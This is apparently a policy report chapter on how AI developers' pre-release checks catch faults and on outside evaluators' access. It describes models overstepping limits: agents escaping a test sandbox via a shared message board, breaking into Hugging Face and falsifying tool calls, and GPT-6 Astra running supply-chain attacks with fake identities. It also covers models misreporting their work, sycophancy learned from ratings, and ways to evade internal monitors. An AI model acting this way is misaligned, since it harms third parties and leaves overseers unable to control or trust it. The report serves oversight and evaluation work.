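The A/B test was particularly unlikely to expose this sycophancy. OpenAI had trained the update with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped weaken the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test relied partly on the same ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in it because of its sycophancy.

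OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was an expert's impression. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an earlier trial with volunteers for some launches. It said it would announce even small updates, because it had expected this one to be too subtle to mention.

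The experts noticed a symptom but did not identify its cause, so they did not fully catch the fault. The developer could still have investigated the symptom, and a day spent asking the model for opinions on bad business plans would probably have been enough to identify the fault.

### Limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of Astra in the summer of 2026 led the company to place the model at the Critical level, which affected who could use it and for what.

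Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Its training data might have included those flaws, so OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also built complete attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

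OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections. It planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities at launch, then extend access to more defenders. It trained Astra to refuse more often. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring that can halt a customer's task if the model seems to be exceeding its authority. It expected these measures to interrupt some legitimate work, including that of people defending their own systems.

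The tests were not the only cause of the delay. OpenAI had paused some of Astra's training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face incident in July, and it held back some larger training runs for future versions until it had secured the environment they would run in.

Later outside tests support the judgement that Astra was far more capable than Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute asked three OpenAI models to take control of part of a simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and Sol failed every time. Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no security staff, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The result is therefore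 better evidence of the difference between the models than of the danger to any real company.

Nobody can observe what the public would have done with an unrestricted Astra, so the amount of harm the limits prevented is unknown. It could be large, or close to zero if the people most able to misuse the model had other tools.

### Two tests that disagree

OpenAI also tested whether Astra might attack something without a user asking it to. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test involved in the Hugging Face incident, and added tempting targets nearby, so that a model could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did.

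The UK institute, which also tested Astra before its release, found the opposite order for Astra and GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes simulations in which models could attack open-source software outside their assignment. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will later install. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack.

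| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: model tries to break into surrounding systems | 56% | 0% |
| UK institute: model completes a supply-chain attack outside its assignment | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both results can be correct, because the two tests presented different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI modelled its test on an incident it had just spent weeks studying, and had trained Astra to respect restrictions more reliably. A new model is likely to do best in situations that resemble its developer's last failure. The institute considers information from past incidents valuable for testing, but says evaluators also need to find failures that no earlier model has shown, which remains an unsolved problem.

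Some features of the institute's test may have raised Astra's rate. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A person who received that reply from a manager might also feel authorised, though probably not to invent identities and deceive strangers. After the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

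These runs took place in a simulation, with the classifiers OpenAI uses to block such activity turned off. Astra sometimes suspected that it was in a simulation, but the institute still thought the model might attempt the same thing outside one.

The release went ahead on 3 September, and AISI published its findings on the 28th. There is a reasonable case for releasing a model despite a result like this, because the test examined the model without the classifiers and monitoring that would be in place for customers. But that case depends heavily on those protections. AISI warned that sandboxing and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee, and OpenAI had already reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol.

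A fall in the total number of serious flags can hide an increase in one of the more worrying behaviours. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra received fewer serious flags than Sol overall, but Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that it received more flags for searching for credentials.

### The model OpenAI held back

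Three and a half weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI cancelled the release because of the results of internal safety tests.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking the user for permission, and used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was better than before at persisting when work became difficult, but Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its authority.

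This is the clearest public case of tests stopping a release. It also suggests OpenAI had kept part of its 2025 promise, since the problems included dishonesty and overreach as well as dangerous knowledge. For GPT-4o, the company had treated deception tests mainly as a way to track progress.

However, the evidence comes from an interview, and OpenAI didn't say how often the model misbehaved or what rate it would have accepted. The company also had other reasons for caution that week, so the same test results might not have stopped a release at another time. It had just paused training of its most capable models after another agent got past its restrictions. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* also mentions a forthcoming Senate hearing and a motion by Florida's attorney general to stop OpenAI deploying new models without outside safety checks.

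OpenAI planned to keep the base model and train it further for later GPT-6 versions. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has a section called "Blocker Deception". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the two new models it released did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

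An assistant that omits an obstacle may be less dishonest than one that misstates its actions, and GPT-6.2 may well have been much better than GPT-6.1. Without rates for both models and a published limit, outsiders can't tell whether the model had improved enough or OpenAI had become more tolerant.

The same card describes a smaller problem that OpenAI's tests caught. Both GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, so the company adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz notes that this only partly solved the problem. Developers may make many such fixes before a launch, but they seldom describe them even this briefly.

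### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The most serious recorded failure happened during testing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure the models' hacking ability, in an environment that was supposed to isolate each agent from the internet and from the other agents. But the agents had access to an internal server that supplied software packages. They used it to leave each other messages, and eventually to help them get out of the environment.

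This had begun months earlier, during training. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach, and tried and failed to get internet access through the package server. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note on the server asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found notes like this and replied. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet.

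OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice what was happening:

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team observed an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no immediate response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
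| 5 July | The package server had failed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its own data |
| 19 July | Another alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems | Staff began stopping the evaluations and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

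The new restrictions held only until 8 July, when agents reached the internet again and started another message board. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. In that time, Hugging Face announced the breach, and OpenAI asked about it without realising its own agents were responsible.

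The alert of 27 June is the most telling entry in the table. The monitoring worked, and the responders correctly traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board, but they let the run continue. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board in early July, and acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. As with GPT-4o, someone had noticed a symptom, but the people with the authority to stop the work did not recognise how serious it was.

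The test also encouraged the behaviour. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of those are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the experimental model to be persistent, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join the board. Evaluators should probably expect a persistent agent to look for an unacceptable way out if they give it an impossible task and don't let it give up.

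### What would have caught it

Several of OpenAI's usual protections were not running. The company had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests to measure what the models could do without them. The agents also lacked the system prompts OpenAI uses to tell its products to stay within bounds, and the automatic reviewer that checks risky actions before they happen. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of some agents inside the company, but it had concentrated on those that helped staff write code rather than on research runs.

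In September OpenAI said that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the incident. That is more relevant to customers than to testing, because the classifiers would have flagged the ExploitGym work itself as unsafe. The company could not have measured the models' full ability with them on.

The other protections are more useful for comparison because a developer could keep them on during a test. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the Codex software and its system prompt could reduce attempts to compromise outside infrastructure to less than one per cent of their previous rate. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also says its present system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

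These claims are plausible, but OpenAI made them after studying the incident closely, and a monitor is easier to build for an attack that has already happened. The outside investigators thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they were not asked to check OpenAI's claims or assess how well the safeguards worked.

Somebody also has to act on an alert and stop the run. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule would have changed the decision of 27 June. The new arrangements were tested on 20 September, when an agent in training got past its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. That was faster than in July, but it still gave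 the agent much longer than the new rule seems to allow. The Hugging Face agents took under 13 hours to get from their first command on one machine to controlling several clusters.

The other gap was in which models were checked. A process that examines models before public release can overlook one that will never be released, even if it is just as capable. OpenAI now plans to run alignment tests throughout development, including on models for internal use only. It also reviewed the experimental model's training and found that the model's attempts to probe its surroundings had become more common over one training run. An audit of checkpoints during that run might have revealed the trend if the auditors had looked for it.

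Other evaluators had similar failures that summer. Help Net Security reports that Claude models gained access to three organisations' systems during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests because a configuration error had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. In August the UK institute disclosed that its staff had noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. CyberScoop quotes the institute's description of "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people". A private testing company made a similar disclosure. The software developer Simon Willison points out that the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they had not escaped, and that it had disabled the model developers' classifiers. He did not find the result surprising.

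### Rebuilding the incident from its records

OpenAI invited three outsiders to work out what the agents had done and why. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, a brief form of embedded assessment, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

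Their two main sources were a copy of the main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and written reasoning of one agent. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long.

They established from these that about 1,200 agents had used the board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined. Many recognised in their reasoning that this was outside their task but took part because they thought it would help the group. A few agents acted as coordinators, and one of them sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

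The records also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents that were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly interested in how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained an answer in the wrong way. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. A log of network traffic could have shown the break-in, but not this mistaken belief.

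OpenAI picked the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators couldn't tell from them how many agents had used the board but stayed out of the attack. After the investigators pointed this out, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The larger set helped the investigators correct some misunderstandings. For instance, they had thought a word that appeared throughout the messages was the name of a project phase, but it was the name of an agent.

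The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which a properly designed audit trail would have included. They gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events. The investigators checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them.

Agents had also falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, although OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but could not rule out subtler falsification. A tamper-evident log would not have helped if the entries were already false when it received them. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control of the server to edit it. The investigators thought it unlikely that any agent had edited the board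 significantly, but had no earlier copy for comparison.

The three investigators could not read this much material in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to read and often failed to emphasise the most important findings.

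Some of the analysis agents' work was wrong. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. The first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first might have been too severe, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

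Sol was also an awkward choice of reader, since about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had been running on it. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which it lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. They believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but say the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

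The main outline is probably reliable, because it is based on thousands of messages and agrees with what OpenAI and Hugging Face found separately. The percentages and the descriptions of motive deserve less confidence, because many of them depend on how an AI classified the text, and people read only a sample of that text.

### Why nobody can calculate a catch rate

It would be useful to know what share of serious faults these checks catch:

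catch rate = serious faults found before release ÷ all serious faults present before release

The public record doesn't show how many problems the checks have stopped or how many have got past them. Developers rarely publish a list of what they found and fixed. OpenAI says it has patched the "vast majority" of the reward hacks it has observed, but it doesn't say how many there were, and the claim leaves out those it never observed. Outsiders also rarely see evidence of a successful repair. If Merrow had fixed its calendar problem and released no system card, its customers would never have known that a passport scan had leaked in a test.

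The denominator is even harder to estimate, because it includes faults nobody has found. GPT-4o's flattery became obvious within two days because it appeared in ordinary conversations with very many people. A model that gives slightly worse legal advice to people who write in Welsh might do so unnoticed for as long as it is in use. Experiments with planted faults measure detection only for those faults, and Deployment Simulation measures the rates of behaviours a grader can recognise.

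Even the known cases are hard to count as successes or failures. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which could operate websites for its users. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent could take control of a session about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents the discovery as a success for outside testing. The centre had early access to the product but found the flaws in the version already on sale, so red teaming caught them only after the checks before release had missed them.

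OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody will find out whether the tests exaggerated the problem. The model might have caused serious trouble, or customers might hardly have noticed the difference from GPT-6 Astra. A mistaken delay produces almost no evidence, unlike a mistaken release, which eventually does if the harm is visible.

These gaps bias the record in both directions, because unreported repairs make the checks look less effective than they are and undiscovered faults make them look more effective. There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out.

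A developer could make a rough estimate from inside. Wijk and colleagues faced a similar problem in judging how complete their transcripts were. They sampled 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95 per cent of the messages. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so they estimated that they held records of a little over 90 per cent of the activity.

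The same reasoning works with two lists of faults. Suppose Merrow has two teams examine checkpoint 44 without talking to each other. The first finds 12 faults and the second finds 10, and six faults are on both lists. The first team has found six of the second team's ten, or 60 per cent. If it found 60 per cent of all the faults, its 12 imply a total of 20:

estimated total = first list × second list ÷ faults on both lists = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

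Together the teams have found 16 different faults (12 + 10 − 6), so about four remain. The estimate is unstable with numbers this small. If only four faults had been on both lists, the estimated total would have been 30, with 12 still to find.

The calculation also assumes that the two teams find faults independently. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy faults, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. If checkpoint 44 had another ten faults that neither team's methods could reveal, the lists would be the same and Merrow would still estimate 20. The investigators' sample was limited in the same way, because it came from one message board and could not include what agents had told each other elsewhere. Merrow would do better to choose teams that work differently, perhaps one with auditor agents and one with human experts, and to treat the estimate as a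 minimum.

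## Who can examine a developer's own checks, and with what access?

Merrow would employ both teams that compare their lists of faults, and it could keep both lists private. An outside examiner could give customers and regulators a second opinion, but how much she could check would depend on what Merrow let her see.

### What each kind of access can verify

| Access | What an outsider can check | What she has to take on trust |
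|---|---|---|
| Public product | How it responds to her own tests | What the developer found before launch |
| Unreleased checkpoint | Whether the candidate passes her tests | How training shaped it, and whether the same version goes on sale |
| Model internals and written reasoning | Whether the model suspects a test or plans something its answer leaves out | When the behaviour began, and why |
| Training data, earlier checkpoints and logs | What training rewarded, and when a behaviour appeared | Whether the records are complete |
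| Live systems and staff | Whether safeguards work as described, and who responds to an alert | Anything outside the agreed scope |

Outsiders can do useful work with the first kind of access. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, which OpenAI called the first exercise of its kind. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in most third-party evaluations, the developer has let testers question an unreleased checkpoint over the internet. Testers can find faults in the model this way, but they learn little about how the developer uses and monitors it.

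Apollo Research (2026) cites evaluation awareness as one reason to give outside evaluators "white-box" access, which lets them look inside the model as well as read its answers.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk in 2025, Anthropic gave it internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees, according to METR. A reviewer can use such documents and interviews to check whether the evidence supports the company's argument, but can't easily tell whether a safeguard works without trying to defeat it.

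In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The staff member found that changing a single setting made an agent's activity look as if it came from somewhere other than Claude Code, so most of it would escape monitoring. A separate bug left subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of a task, unmonitored. METR called the first flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Questioning a model checkpoint would not have revealed either flaw, because both were in the monitoring system.

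Charnock and colleagues count METR's three weeks at Anthropic as an embedded assessment, in which evaluators usually work in the developer's offices and have access similar to an employee's.

### Why the final checkpoint may come too late

Apollo argues, in Charnock and colleagues' summary, that evaluators should examine training because of scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another aim. Training may accidentally reward this. At first the model may write its plan openly in its reasoning. Later it may stop writing the plan down, or learn to describe it in innocent terms, and still act on it. An evaluator who receives only the final checkpoint could then find no trace of a plan that was visible halfway through training.

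Suppose checkpoint 20 of Merrow's assistant sometimes wrote "the customer won't notice the extra fee", and checkpoint 44 never does. Merrow may have trained the behavior away, or the assistant may only have stopped mentioning it. An examiner with both checkpoints and the training examples used between them could at least investigate which is more likely.

Two findings that Charnock and colleagues cite support parts of this argument. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3 model, the share of cases in which it said it was being tested rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent, so a tendency can change a lot within a single run. Anthropic's automated alignment tests failed to detect severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus, although the model readily joined a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. The findings show that a clean result at the end can be misleading,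 though neither shows the whole sequence, in which a visible plan disappears from view but continues to guide the model.

Examining a model's training needn't delay its release. A developer can give evaluators access to earlier checkpoints while training continues, in the same way it gives access to a finished model. Apollo suggests that a first pilot could use tests that the evaluators write and the developer runs. It also argues that a small sample of training data is much less commercially sensitive than the full dataset.

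Apollo Research accepts that developers know their own training runs better than an outsider could. It thinks outsiders can contribute expertise in detecting scheming, which they could build by working with several developers. They can also report a conclusion without revealing the secrets behind it. This arrangement would require many developers to take part. Apollo does this kind of work, so it stands to benefit from the proposal, but the case for examining earlier checkpoints is the same whoever examines them.

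### What developers are afraid of

A developer that opens its systems to outsiders gives attackers another organisation to target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The theft of a key to an unreleased model would be more serious.

Working on site can reduce this risk, since the developer can supply the computers and keep them in the building. But it increases the risk to trade secrets. An evaluator who sits among engineers may overhear plans unrelated to safety, and she may work for a competitor the next year. Charnock and colleagues suggest escorts, limits on what evaluators can take away, and a waiting period before they may join a rival. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they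 have supervised.

Lawyers also worry that an evaluator's notes could become evidence in court. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report by the security consultants who had investigated it. This is a practical concern for OpenAI, which California sued in November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Charnock and colleagues also point out that a company that volunteers for scrutiny takes on legal and reputational risks that it could avoid by refusing.

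Outside evaluation also takes work on both sides. Developers have to vet evaluators, set up their access and find staff to answer questions, and the few organisations able to do the evaluations have to take people off other projects. But much of the developer's part is like hiring a few new employees, which large AI companies do all the time.

Evaluators, like developers, need to keep some information private. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a test loses much of its value if the developer can see the questions in advance. Technical methods can sometimes protect both sides. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff describing an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This works for a fixed set of questions, but an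 investigator who asks an engineer why a monitor failed has to reveal what she is looking for.

### Seven decisions about an embedded assessment

Charnock and colleagues' paper, published in September 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, sets out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators need to settle.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, restrictions on those agents, model alignment, or other areas | At least the first three |
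| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of an employee doing similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do assessments happen? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Ongoing, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
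| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Both sides agree them beforehand |
| What becomes public? | Nothing, the fact of the review, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually government |

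The recommendations on refusal and redaction matter most to a reader deciding whether to trust a report. A developer could refuse a request for information only for a specific reason that it shares with the evaluators. It could remove sensitive details from a report, but not findings that merely embarrass it, and the evaluators would say whether the missing details mattered to their conclusions. The developer would also publish which recommendations it meant to follow.

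Continuous access lets an evaluator come back to check whether a repair still works, which is useful because monitoring systems can change every few weeks. But she may become friendly with the people she examines and reluctant to embarrass them. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who work elsewhere review her findings from time to time. Rotating evaluators would also help, if there were enough of them.

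### What Anthropic has set up

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR can publish findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

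Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture remain off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work with other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share those details when there is a strong enough reason. It has encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks.

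METR has the highest of three planned levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, starts at this level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

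A separate METR project provided an early test of how redaction works in practice. After studying internal data and interviewing staff for 11 weeks, METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. The estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful for its conclusions.

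Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details would help other companies go faster too, which would make the risks worse. That is a sensible reason, but it is also convenient for a company that competes with them. Readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see, though METR was at least able to tell them so. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could state that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

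### OpenAI's four agreements

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, OpenAI embedded one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research to test the system that monitors its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI says it has repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the repairs.

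In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, with redactions |
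| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to help OpenAI find and fix problems | Some findings as the work progresses, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results | Findings, with redactions |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

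Apollo's assessment is the most clearly defined. A team of six will spend four months testing four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim could be false, and each needs different evidence. A bad training example would count against the first, and a single incident in the logs could disprove the third. Testing these claims is much more informative than asking whether a model is safe, but the assessment may miss problems that nobody thought to include.

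Apollo's rules on staff interviews are stricter than its rules on documents. If an engineer tells the team that a monitor was off for a week in June, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A complete log of the monitor's activity would show whether it was off without anyone's permission being needed, so outsiders have good reason to ask for the audit trail as well as the interview.

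METR can choose its own priorities within the one training run. It will receive samples of checkpoints, records of what the model did in training, and the results of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on a wider assessment of monitoring but not on its scope. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with about eight more weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

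### Is that the access of an employee?

Critics say OpenAI's new safety program doesn't give outside assessors enough access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who notes that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of feasibility, security or intellectual property. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases the company also approves the individual assessors.

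Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar objections. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knows what they needed, though researchers who have just lost their jobs may not be neutral. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether a company follows its own safety rules, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. He still welcomes the agreements as a first step.

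OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive models and tools.

That may well be true, and the checkpoints and training records are more than most outsiders have ever seen. But that access doesn't make up for being limited to a list of approved colleagues, when an employee can usually ask a nearby colleague why a test was cancelled. In October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which OpenAI's terms with Apollo do not reliably provide. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to GovAI's recommendations on publication, staff and duration, although METR's November report shows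 how much even that kind of arrangement may leave out.

### Who chooses the examiner?

Both companies chose their own examiners. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften her criticism, even if she is unpaid. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but they have given it access and free use of their models, which it uses for research as well as evaluations. Losing that access would hurt both kinds of work.

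Commercial ties create a more familiar conflict. Anthropic requires independent evaluators to have no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially. It has also chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. It may still do careful work, but a reader would want to know what it stands to lose by publishing an unfavorable report. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is awkward for a different reason. Its main task is to help the researchers whose models it studies.

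Some safeguards already exist. Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company. METR does not share the embedded team's work at Anthropic with METR researchers on other projects there. Neither rule stops a developer from choosing a more agreeable evaluator next time. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that some critics compare the arrangement to conflicts of interest in accounting and want governments to regulate instead.

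### What the law requires

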